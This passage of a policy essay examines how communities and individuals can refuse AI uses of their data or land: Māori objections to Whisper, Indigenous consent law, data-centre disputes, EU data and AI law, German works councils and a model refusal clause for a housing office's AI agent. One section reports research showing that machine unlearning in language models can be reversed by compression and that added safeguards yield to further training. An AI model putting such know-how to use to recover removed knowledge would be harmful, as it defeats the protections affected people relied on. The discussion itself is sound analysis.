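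Yet Whisper can transcribe Māori, though poorly. On a standard test, its best version made about 38 errors per 100 words, compared with three for Spanish. Either it learned to do this from the translation data, or the training data included some written Māori under another label. In both cases, a refusal that covered only "transcription data" would not have prevented transcription.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, mmitchell asked for work with Māori on how others may use their data and for new versions of Whisper trained without the language. Another participant replied that only OpenAI could retrain Whisper, because it had released the models but not the dataset. He suggested a setting that would stop Whisper from choosing Māori as the language of a transcript.

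Mahelona then joined the discussion and asked more basic questions about what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it. Without that information, a speaker cannot find out whether her voice is in the dataset, so she cannot ask anyone to remove it. Any veto over training therefore depends on a record of what the developer used.

### What can still be undone after training

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
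|---|---|---|
| Deleting data from the dataset | Future models do not learn from it | Every existing model, and copies of the data elsewhere |
| Retraining without the data | The new model owes nothing to it | Copies of the old model, and any data the developer missed |
| Machine unlearning | The model does worse on the refused material | Often some knowledge that others can recover |
| Output blocking | The system stops producing one kind of output | Everything the model learned |

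Retraining is the most complete remedy but also the most expensive, and it only excludes the data the developer finds. If OpenAI removed everything labelled Māori, it would miss Māori speech under other labels. It also could not recall the copies of Whisper that people have already downloaded.

Machine unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result with less computation. The developer usually trains the model a little further so that it gets worse at the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this lasts. Language models treated with methods meant to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After a routine compression that stores each weight in four bits, they retained 83%. Unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge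 rather than removed it, so someone who compressed the model to run it on a cheaper computer could bring the knowledge back by accident.

Leaving material out from the start seems to last much longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. Neither experiment involved speech or a community's refusal, but both support asking before training. The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt contained it, so keeping a tenant's file out of training is not enough if the agent can look it up later.

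Output blocking is quick and suits some objections. If Māori speakers mainly objected to Whisper producing poor Māori text, the suggested setting would address that for anyone who used the setting. But people who run their own copy of Whisper can leave the setting out, and it does nothing for a speaker who objects to the training itself.

The housing office is much better placed than OpenAI to retrain. It has the files and, unless it has given the model away, the only copy of the model. If it started with a supplier's model and trained it further on tenancy records, it can go back to the supplier's version and repeat only the further training, without the refused files. It could save money by collecting refusals and retraining every few months.

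### Open science, membership and shared data

Supporters of open data object that restrictions slow research and deprive everyone of the results, including the people who refuse. For example, New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, and the statistics office filled much of the gap with records from other government agencies. If Māori had held and used a veto over that use of their records, the census would have undercounted them badly.

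The usual reply is that openness mainly benefits those with the money and skills to exploit it. Te Hiku Media argues in its *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers another of its tools, that many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods. This is persuasive for speech data, which a large company can turn into a product sooner than a small charity can, but less so for census records, because the affected people themselves need accurate counts. Data sovereignty does not have to mean refusing everything. During the Covid pandemic, tribes used government data on Māori vaccination rates to decide which neighbourhoods to visit, and they wanted more data, on terms that let them act on it.

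It is harder to decide who holds a veto when membership is disputed. Carroll and colleagues hold that Indigenous peoples keep the right to set their own rules of membership, and they distinguish peoples with sovereignty from organisations that lack it. On this view, a government should not decide who counts as Indigenous, but that doesn't settle who holds a particular veto. Jones told Chandran that the decision about Siri belonged to Māori, and also that the communities a dataset came from should decide about its use. These principles could conflict. If a dataset came from speakers in the far north who agreed to its use in a voice assistant, but most other Māori opposed it, the second principle would allow the use and the first would not. A Māori programmer who wanted to build on Whisper might disagree with both.

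Te Hiku avoids some of this by claiming guardianship only over what people have entrusted to it. That gives it a clear mandate, but leaves no guardian who can refuse on behalf of the language as a whole.

Several groups may also have a claim to the same data. CARE's definition of Indigenous data includes information about non-Indigenous people who live in Indigenous communities, so a collective decision would sometimes bind people who had no part in it. Local Contexts has a "Multiple Communities" label for shared material, which at least prevents a researcher from assuming that one group speaks for the rest. The label does not settle what happens if one group agrees and another refuses. For training on sacred or sensitive material, requiring every group's agreement seems safer, because a group that refused could not remove the knowledge from the model afterward. But applying the same rule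 to ordinary records would let one small group block training on a great deal of data.

### A clause for the former tenants' files

A former tenant can refuse what happens to her file after it is collected, but she cannot usefully refuse the collection itself, because the office needed the file to manage her tenancy. The *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template*, which New Zealand's Far North District Council offers for Māori maps and knowledge, addresses outsiders' retention of data as well as their use of it. The clause below also addresses both, and it follows Te Hiku in covering whatever the office derives from the file.

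> **Scope of refusal.** A former tenant may refuse any of these uses of her file, at any time and without giving a reason: (1) *training*, using the file to train, adjust or test a model; (2) *lookup*, letting the agent read the file when it handles another person's case; (3) *output*, letting the agent name or describe her to anyone except staff dealing with her own tenancy; and (4) *transfer*, giving or selling the file, or a model trained on it, to anyone outside the office. "File" includes copies, summaries and data derived from it, with or without her name. The office may keep the file where the law requires, but only for that purpose. Contractors must delete their copies when she refuses. If she has not answered, the office must treat all four uses as refused. A randomly chosen panel of former tenants may permit training on the files of people who have not answered, but it may not overrule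 anyone who has refused. If she refuses training after it has taken place, the office must delete her file from the training data at once and, within 90 days, replace the model with one trained without her file. Unlearning or blocking outputs does not satisfy this duty. The office must record which files it used for each version of the model, and tell any former tenant who asks whether hers was among them. Permission for one use does not extend to another, and the office must ask again before any use not listed here.

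## Making a refusal binding: lessons from consent to projects on land

The clause for the former tenants' files sets out what the housing office must do after a refusal but doesn't force the office to comply. Indigenous peoples have faced the same problem for decades in disputes over mines, dams and pipelines on their land. They rely on the standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which requires a government to seek a people's agreement before a project begins. Countries differ widely in what happens when the people refuse.

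### What the words mean

FPIC rests mainly on two texts. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a 1989 treaty, binds the roughly two dozen states that have ratified it. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples has much wider support, since the General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 143 votes to 4. But it is not a treaty, and its preamble describes it as "a standard of achievement".

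*Free* means that nobody has forced, threatened or manipulated the people into agreeing. This is harder to judge when a project divides them. In Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026), Roberto Anacé, a leader of the Anacé people in Brazil, blames a planned TikTok data centre for separating relatives and causing fights.

*Prior* means before the government approves the project. In a 2007 case about the Saramaka people of Suriname, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that consultation must start in the early stages of a plan. The community then has time to discuss the plan internally, and the state can still respond to its views.

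*Informed* means people know what the project involves, including its environmental and health risks. Nondisclosure agreements can make this impossible by hiding how much water and energy a data centre would use, and sometimes even which company is building it. The news site ICT reports that council members of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma struggled to get information about a possible data centre.

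*Consent* is a decision that Indigenous peoples make through their own institutions. *EMRIP19* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' statement to a UN meeting, rejects the idea that they can give consent by clicking a box. It argues that Indigenous knowledge is collective, so customary law and collective procedures should govern decisions about its use.

### Whether FPIC is a veto

Most of the provisions on consent only require the state to try to get a people's agreement, so a refusal need not stop a project. Article 32 of the Declaration tells states to consult "in order to obtain" consent before they approve a project, and ILO Convention 169 requires consultation "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". The Declaration is stricter in a few situations, such as relocating a people or storing hazardous materials on their land, which it rules out without their consent.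 ILO's *Consultation and participation* (2021) lists relocation as a case where the Convention also requires consent, but if the people refuse, the Convention still allows the state to move them after a legal procedure such as a public inquiry.

James Anaya, the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples from 2008 to 2014, thought it unhelpful to argue about vetoes. In a 2009 report he wrote that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives them no general veto but makes consent the aim of consultation. He added that if a project would have a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory, there is a strong presumption that it should not go ahead without their consent. In some cases the presumption becomes a prohibition. This gives a people facing a huge dam almost as much protection as a veto, but someone else may decide whether the impact is large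 enough to require their consent.

The Saramaka judgment made a similar distinction. Suriname had granted logging and mining concessions on the territory of the Saramaka, whose ancestors had escaped from slavery, and argued that the state owned all natural resources. The court held that the Saramaka had property rights, which the state could restrict for a legitimate aim if the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and did not endanger their survival as a people. Before granting any concession, the state had to ensure their effective participation, guarantee them a reasonable benefit, and have independent experts assess the impact. For a large project with a major impact on the territory, it also had to obtain their consent.

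The judgment did not define a major impact. In a later interpretation, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied the duty to large projects that could affect the integrity of the Saramaka's lands and natural resources, which still leaves much room for dispute. Getting Suriname to comply has been even harder. MacKay (2018) notes that when the court judged a later case against Suriname, it was well aware of the country's "protracted non-compliance" with the Saramaka ruling.

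Canadian courts have moved towards consent without accepting a veto. In *Haida Nation* (2004), the Supreme Court required governments to consult Indigenous groups that claim land but have not yet proved their title, and held that this gave the groups no veto. Once a group has proved title, *Tsilhqot'in Nation* (2014) requires a government that wants to use the land to either get the group's consent or show a compelling public purpose and a proportionate effect on the group. The group's power is a strong qualified objection, because a court can still decide that the government's reasons outweigh the group's refusal.

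British Columbia passed a law in 2019 to bring its legislation into line with the Declaration, and the federal parliament did the same in 2021. In *Kebaowek First Nation* (February 2025), a case about a nuclear waste site near the Ottawa River, the Federal Court held that, under the federal law, regulators must interpret their duty to consult in light of the Declaration. It sent the approval back for more consultation aimed at reaching agreement, but stated that FPIC is not a veto. In *Gitxaala* (December 2025), British Columbia's Court of Appeal held that the 2019 law gave the Declaration immediate legal effect, and that the province's system for registering mineral claims was inconsistent with it. In response, the premier promised to amend the law. First Nations that win such cases gain time and a better procedure, but the government can usually still approve the project afterwards.

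### What happens after a "no"

Elsewhere, some laws let a refusal stop a project directly. They differ in how the project can come back.

| Regime | Effect of a refusal | How the project can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Territory, Australia | No exploration licence | The company asks again after five years, or the national government declares that the national interest requires the licence |
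| Philippines | No government permit | Officials accept the agreement of other supposed leaders |
| Colombia, town votes since 2018 | No legal effect on the permit | The national government approves it |
| Nevada, nuclear waste | A pause while Congress decides | Both houses of Congress vote for the site |

Traditional owners in Australia's Northern Territory have one of the strongest vetoes. Under the *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976*, they can refuse mineral exploration on their land. A submission to the Productivity Commission about barriers to exploration estimates that the Act applies to about half of the Territory. The Northern Land Council's *Mining Exploration and Production* quotes Justice Woodward, whose inquiry led to the Act, as arguing that denying Aboriginal people the right to prevent mining would "deny the reality of their land rights".

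Companies apply to a Land Council, a public body that consults the owners. In one year, probably in the early 2000s, the Central Land Council received 65 applications. It consented to 35 and refused 15, and companies withdrew 18 during negotiations. These outcomes add up to 68, presumably because some applications came from earlier years. The council refused 30% of the applications it decided, so owners do use the veto, but they agree more often.

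Since the Australian Government's *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment Act (No. 3) 1987* changed the mining rules, owners have been able to refuse only at the exploration stage. If they accept exploration, they can negotiate the terms of a later mine but not refuse it. The argument for this rule is that few companies would pay to explore if the owners could then block the mine. The drawback is that the owners must decide before anyone knows what is underground.

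The national-interest override has been less of a problem because governments do not appear to have used it. Much of the rest of Australia has no veto. The Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements* explains that the Native Title Act, which covers other land, gives only a right to negotiate. The council says it has still won agreements that protect sacred sites.

The Philippine Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 is stricter on paper. Government agencies may not issue a mining or logging permit for ancestral land until the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples certifies that the community has consented. The Act defines consent as a consensus of all members under their own customary law, free from outside manipulation. A company that needs the certificate has a strong incentive to find leaders who will agree. On Mount Canatuan in Mindanao, which is sacred to the Subanon people,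 the commission recognised a newly created council of elders that supported a gold mine. Traditional Subanon leaders said the council did not represent them and so could not consent for them. Their customary court also rejected the council, but the mine went ahead.

In Colombia, residents used local referendums to oppose mines. These votes were open to all residents and separate from the consultation that Colombia owes to Indigenous peoples. In March 2017 the town of Cajamarca voted by 6,165 to 76 against mining, and AngloGold Ashanti suspended work on a large gold project there. The Constitutional Court ended the legal force of such votes in October 2018, in a case about an oil project at Cumaral. It ruled that a town could not ban extraction by referendum, because the subsoil belongs to the state and the national government must share in the decision. The court asked Congress to create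 another way for towns to take part. A city that gave its districts a veto over AI could face the same problem if a national law gave the decision to someone else.

The US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let a state veto a nuclear waste repository, but Congress could override the veto by a simple majority in each house, without having to prove that the site was necessary. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, objected to a repository at Yucca Mountain in April 2002, and by July both houses had overridden him, the House by 306 votes to 117. The Western Shoshone, who claim the land under an 1863 treaty, also opposed the site.

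Yet Yucca Mountain still holds no waste. Nevada contested the licence application, and one of its senators, Harry Reid, became Senate majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and the funding soon ended. Nevada won through delay and political influence, which a housing district or a small tribe could not count on.

### A refusal without legal force

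Some refusals work without legal backing. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna in northern Sweden for SCoPEx, a project to study whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. The first flight would only have tested the equipment. In February the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to oppose it, citing the risks of the technology and the lack of consultation. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. The project's advisory committee also recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

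The Saami Council had no legal power to stop the balloon, and opposition from environmental groups probably helped its objection succeed. The researchers also depended on a launch company that cared about its reputation and on an advisory committee that had not yet approved the flight. A housing office that already owned its software and had a firm political mandate would be much less exposed to such pressure.

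### Data centres on Indigenous land

AI data centres have brought the dispute over FPIC into technology policy. The clearest refusals have come from peoples who govern their own territory. According to Futurism's *Dark Deeds*, a start-up asked leaders of the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma to sign a nondisclosure agreement and a letter of intent. The tribal council instead voted 24 to 0 for a permanent moratorium on data centres. Mongabay also reports moratoriums by the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians. Other nations want the business, such as the Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta, which has a 51% stake in a planned 650-megawatt centre.

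Peoples without recognised control of the land have done worse. *Input on technologies related to climate change* (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026) points out that the Anacé have long claimed the area where TikTok's $10 billion data centre is to stand. The authorities must consult Indigenous communities before construction, and Anacé leaders say that their right to be consulted was ignored. They asked federal authorities in 2025 to cancel the project, but by July 2026 their case had made no progress. Treaties have not prevented similar disputes in North America. *Indigenous Peoples Push Back as Data Centers Expand Across North America* (IC Magazine, 2026) describes the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation's challenge to Wonder Valley, a data centre and industrial park proposed on treaty territory in Alberta. *Big Tech Is Trampling Native Treaty Rights to Build Data Centers* (Ironcloud, 2026) accuses the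 developer of a 1,400-acre site in New Mexico, intended for Oracle and OpenAI, of avoiding tribal consent.

Fast approval can also defeat consent. *What India's Forest Rights Act Can Teach Us About Data Centers* (Patil, 2026) reports that a Google and Adani campus in Andhra Pradesh received environmental clearance in nine days, although it encroaches on a wildlife sanctuary's protected surroundings. Patil looks to India's Forest Rights Act for a better model. The best-known use of that law concerned the Niyamgiri hills in Odisha, where the company Vedanta wanted to mine bauxite. In 2013 the Supreme Court referred the religious and community claims to village assemblies. All 12 opposed the mine, and the environment ministry then rejected it. The Act protects people who live in and depend on forests, so it would not help everyone near a data centre.

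In July 2026, Indigenous delegates took these complaints to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the International Indian Treaty Council asked the mechanism to study data centres, especially their water use, and to support peoples calling for a moratorium until the dangers are addressed. The council cited a planned Meta centre near Edmonton that would use more than seven billion litres of water a year, without the consent of the treaty nations it affects. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus asked for specific guidance on AI, and a Russian legal scholar proposed a complaints mechanism.

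Governments were more cautious. The European Union's *19th Session* (2026) endorses "respecting the principle" of FPIC for AI systems that affect Indigenous peoples, but does not address what should happen if a people refuses. The Expert Mechanism can recommend a moratorium but cannot impose one. It planned to report to the Human Rights Council at the Council's session in September and October, according to The Implementation Project (2026). The Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista, one of the invited speakers, asked whether "we or anyone else on the planet have a right to refusal."

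### Terms for the district's veto

The land cases suggest how a city could write the district's veto over the housing agent, assuming a randomly selected panel of residents and waiting families holds it.

The city should ask the panel before the office signs a contract with a supplier. After that, a refusal would waste public money, and officials would press the panel to agree. Before the contract, the panel will not know much about how the agent behaves, just as traditional owners do not know what is underground before drilling. But a software trial is much cheaper than drilling, so the panel could approve a three-month trial on past cases and keep its right to refuse the full system.

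The panel will also need its own expert, because the office and its supplier know far more about the agent than its members do. Whoever pays should not be able to influence the advice. Nevada received federal grants for its own technical review from a fund that nuclear utilities had paid into. The Northern Territory's Land Councils draw on an account that grows with mining on Aboriginal land, which could give them a reason to favour mines. The housing office could pay a fixed sum whatever the panel decides, and the panel could choose the expert. The city should also forbid nondisclosure agreements that stop panel members from discussing the system with other residents.

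After a refusal, the office should have to wait before it asks again. A five-year wait may be reasonable for a mineral deposit, which will still be there, but an AI system could improve a great deal in that time, so one year would probably be enough. The office could ask sooner if an independent body agreed that the office had fixed the problem behind the refusal. For example, if the panel refused because the agent ranked large families too low, a new interface would not count as a fix.

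The term allowing a refusal to be overridden is the hardest to write. A court would decide on overrides more independently than the city council, which runs the housing office. The court could set a refusal aside only on a ground the city had written down in advance, such as an immediate danger to homeless families that no other way of allocating flats could prevent. The office would have to prove that the ground applied, and the override would expire after six months unless the court renewed it.

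### Projects without a boundary

A mine has to be where the ore is, so the people who control the land have something the company cannot get elsewhere. Data centres are easier to move. If the Seminole Nation refuses one, the developer can look for a site just outside its territory, where the building might still draw on the same water and electricity supplies. Software is even easier to move, because a company can run a service from another country without using any land where the affected people live.

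The housing office is an unusually favourable case because it serves one city and cannot move. If a private company ranked tenants for landlords across the country, no single district could stop the service, and residents of a district that refused would still be ranked when they applied for flats elsewhere. Either the veto would have to apply to something the company depends on, such as its contracts with landlords or its access to credit records, or a national body would have to hold it.

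It is also harder to tell when a software project has changed enough to need new consent. A mining company may follow one plan for decades, while the supplier of the housing agent might replace the underlying model every few months. The panel would struggle to keep up if every update needed a vote, but without any further votes the office could win approval for a modest system and gradually turn it into a very different one. The city could require a new vote when the agent starts to use a new kind of data, affect a new group of people or act without an officer's approval.

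A veto over a project on land has to come before work starts, because a flooded valley or an open pit is permanent. The office can switch software off, so the panel could let the agent start and still refuse it a year later, provided that the office had kept enough staff to rank applicants by hand.

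## What AI law already lets third parties refuse

Existing law would give little support to a district that wanted a veto over the housing agent. It gives individuals more support, but most of their rights let the operator continue once it has explained itself or given strong enough reasons. The closest things to true vetoes are in laws about workplaces, police equipment and photographs, and in an EU ban on AI "nudification" that took effect on 2 December 2026.

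### European rights, from weakest to strongest

The EU has two main laws in this area. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems and attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" ones. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify both in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

Only the AI part has become law. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The GDPR part is still a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position in October 2026. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to follow in February.

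| Right | What a person can refuse | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | Nothing, but she can ask for reasons | Main duties for these systems start in December 2027 |
| Objection (GDPR, Article 21(1)) | Use of her data, unless the operator shows compelling grounds | Unchanged |
| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | A serious decision that no human made, with three exceptions | Unchanged, though the Commission has proposed a rewrite |
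| Objection to direct marketing (GDPR, Article 21(2) and (3)) | Any use of her data for marketing | Unchanged |
| Nudification ban (AI Act, Article 5) | Sexual or intimate fakes of her, without having to object | In effect since 2 December 2026 |

When an organisation relies on a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The housing applicant would probably qualify, because the high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential services. The neighbour would not, since nobody has made a decision about her.

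The Omnibus moved the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. It is less clear whether the applicant can already use Article 86, because that right applies only if the system counts as high-risk.

The right to object in Article 21(1) applies only when an operator relies on a public task or on its "legitimate interests", and the person must give reasons that relate to her own situation. The operator must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh hers, or needs the data for a legal claim. A former tenant who had fled a violent partner would have a strong case for keeping her file away from the agent, while a dislike of AI alone would be a weak reason.

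The GDPR proposal could strengthen this right for AI training. The Commission wants to confirm that companies may train on personal data under legitimate interests, and EAIF (2026) writes in a position statement that companies could not override the accompanying right to object. The Council's version also includes a right to object, according to Rudl. But public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so the change would probably not help the former tenants of a city office.

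The right to object to direct marketing is already absolute. If the office used the neighbour's details to advertise home insurance, she could stop it without giving a reason, assuming the office complied. She has no such power over a request for a reference. One likely reason is that stopping an advertisement hardly affects anyone else, whereas a missing reference may hurt the applicant.

Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, Article 22 would still apply if an officer at the office simply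 signed whatever list the agent produced. An officer who really weighed each case could still use the ranking, so the applicant can insist on human judgment but cannot exclude the agent from the process.

The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22. An early Council draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Even consultation is weak in these laws. Article 27 of the AI Act makes some organisations assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. At the last stage, negotiators removed a requirement to involve affected people and civil society, as Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) records. The final Act only encourages their involvement. The GDPR directs organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they use when they assess a risky project.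 But a simple survey could be enough under the official guidelines, as Kaminski and Malgieri point out in *Impacted stakeholder participation in AI and data governance* (2025).

### The robotaxi and the pedestrian

All the GDPR rights assume that the operator holds data about a person it can identify. *The Third-Party Privacy Problem* (Sella-Villa, 2026) uses a driverless taxi to show how this assumption may not hold. The taxi crosses the road in front of a woman standing on a street corner. To drive safely, it has to classify her as a person rather than a mailbox, locate her and track her for a short time. It stores some of this information, and the company later uses it to train other taxis, though she is not a passenger and never agreed to any of this.

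If the company cannot tell who she is, the data may not count as personal at all. The data may still show what kinds of people use that corner, and companies or police can act on that. Even if the GDPR applies, it gives the company several legal grounds for processing her data without her consent. The AI Act treats the safety systems of vehicles as high-risk, but Sella-Villa finds that its protection for third parties is also lacking.

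A veto over everything the taxi senses would be dangerous, because a car that ignored pedestrians who had refused could hit them. A workable veto would have to cover storage and training but not momentary sensing. The company would then need to recognise the woman to know she had refused, which means identifying people it otherwise would not. Deleting or blurring everyone by default avoids this, though Sella-Villa warns that removing details about people can make the safety systems less effective.

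The housing office does not have this problem with its former tenants, since their names are on the files. They are more like the former clients in another of Sella-Villa's examples, where a law firm's AI system processes all its records, including theirs.

### German works councils

German employees have a much stronger power than any in the GDPR. A works council is a body that a company's employees elect to represent them. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" broadly, so the rule covers any technology that could be used this way, whatever the employer intends. This includes much workplace software, because it logs who did what.

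If the two sides cannot agree, either can call a conciliation board. It has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. If the sides cannot agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one. The chair stays out of the first vote and breaks a tie in the second. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement. Until then the employer may not go ahead, and the works council can ask a court to stop it from doing so. Under most FPIC rules, by contrast, a government that has genuinely sought agreement can proceed without it.

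The works council's veto therefore binds the employer but not the board, which can approve the system on conditions, for example that managers never see figures for individual employees. This prevents a holdout, because a council that refuses everything risks getting worse terms from the board than it could have negotiated. The employer also has a reason to negotiate, since a board takes time and the employer pays for it. Since 2021 the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess AI, so the council doesn't have to argue that it needs one.

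The scope is narrow, however. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts, so the employer could not monitor their use. And a works council represents only employees. It could negotiate over how a private landlord's AI agent logged the letting staff, but not over how the agent treated applicants.

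### City councils and surveillance technology

Some American cities require departments to get the elected council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. Kaminski and Malgieri describe Seattle's rule, which applies to every city department and gives the council a binding veto over these purchases.

The people under surveillance have less power. In Seattle, a seven-member working group assesses each technology's effect on civil liberties, and at least five of its members must represent organisations that serve communities with a history of heavy surveillance. Oakland has a Privacy Advisory Commission, which grew out of protests against a plan that included cameras in schools and public housing. Both bodies only advise, so residents who object must persuade councillors.

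Such ordinances would apply to the housing agent only if it counted as surveillance technology. An agent that asks neighbours how a family behaves might qualify, but a city lawyer could argue that it is ordinary office software.

### Faces, voices and bodies

The law has long let people refuse some uses of their likeness. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without asking her. The public was outraged, and the next year the state made it illegal to use a person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Germany's 1907 law on images goes further by requiring consent to publish almost any picture of a person, with exceptions for news, public gatherings and people who appear in the background.

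Some laws forbid companies to use a person's face or voice without permission, and newer ones have adapted this opt-in veto to AI. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get written permission before they collect a scan of someone's face, and people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects voices as well as pictures, and it also covers companies whose software is mainly for imitating people without permission. But most likeness laws restrict publication or commercial use, so they may not stop a developer from training on a photograph it never shows anyone.

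The EU's nudification ban applies the same principle to a class of AI systems. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban prohibits systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without her "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It also covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

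A provider breaks the ban if it built the system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it has no adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. Edits that do not expose more of a person's body fall outside the ban.

The woman in the picture does not have to find it, object to it or even know that the system exists. Earlier rules left most of the finding and objecting to her. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. The researchers argue that existing EU rules apply only after the harm and rely on victims to report it. New American and British rules set a 48-hour deadline for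 removal, but by then others may have copied the image.

A ban still has to be enforced. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban took effect. They had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one site that appeared to be gone was under Estonian law. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading. One day is too short to judge the ban, but many of these sites operate from outside the EU, where regulators will find it hard to collect fines.

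The fines may also be smaller than they look. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky explains. A site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

### A group right to contest

Individuals hold all these rights except those of the works council and the city council. An applicant who wins her objection gets a new decision, but the agent keeps ranking everyone else. Kaminski and Malgieri propose letting groups contest a system together.

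In one version, the regulator tracks the share of people who use their individual rights to contest or opt out. Once that share passes a threshold, the operator must reassess the risks, redesign the system if necessary and notify the regulator. At a much higher share, the regulator could withdraw the system. In another version, if one representative shows that a system discriminates against a neighbourhood or otherwise harms it, the operator must redo its decisions for the whole group.

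This would fix a gap that they illustrate with Colorado's AI law. A company could consult a community under a voluntary standard, hear that it opposes the system, and go ahead anyway. Following the standard helps the company defend itself against enforcement, so the attorney general might never learn of the objection.

The proposal does not give third parties a veto, since a regulator or the operator still decides what follows from the challenge. Thresholds also favour large groups. Suppose the office has 2,000 applicants and sets the threshold at 10%. If the agent treats the 60 wheelchair users among them badly, they could all object and still be 140 objections short. The representative version suits them better. Kaminski and Malgieri warn that a system with few objections is not necessarily acceptable, because people may be too vulnerable to object.

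### The American objection to neighbours' vetoes

A law that gives private people a veto over someone else's plans can violate the US Constitution. Richmond, Virginia, once let the owners of two-thirds of the property along a street decide how far back new houses had to stand. In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because it let some owners restrict others' property for selfish reasons or on a whim, with no standard to guide them.

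*Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928) concerned a home for elderly poor people in Seattle. The trustee wanted to replace it with a larger one, but needed written consent from the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet. The Court objected that the neighbours had no official duty, could refuse arbitrarily, and faced no review.

*Larkin v. Grendel's Den* (1982) concerned a Massachusetts law that let churches and schools block liquor licences within 500 feet of them. A church in Harvard Square blocked a licence for the restaurant next door. The US Supreme Court ruled for the restaurant, mainly because the law gave government power to a religious body, but it also criticised the veto as "standardless".

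The cases allow some private vetoes. In 1917 the Court upheld a Chicago ban on billboards in residential blocks that neighbours could lift by consenting. The city had made the restriction itself, and the neighbours could only relax it. The distinction is slight, since both the Chicago and Seattle laws required the neighbours' consent, but it suggests that a city should first prohibit a risky kind of AI system and then let the district permit it. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Court also upheld a law that let householders, entirely at their own discretion, stop a company from sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. The neighbour's veto over messages to herself resembles this one because she controls only what reaches her, not anyone else's property.

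The district's veto is more exposed, especially if it covers a private landlord's system. A veto over the city's own agent is safer, because the city would mainly be restricting itself, although the supplier might still sue. There are three ways to strengthen it:

- **Standards.** The city lists the grounds for refusal, such as unequal treatment of families or contact with people outside the application.
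- **Review.** The panel gives written reasons, and a court can set aside a refusal that has no basis in the listed grounds.
- **A public body.** The panel's members serve as public officials, as jurors do, or the panel recommends and the city council decides. A referendum of the whole city is another option, since the Court held in *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976) that voters who decide for themselves are not private parties exercising borrowed power.

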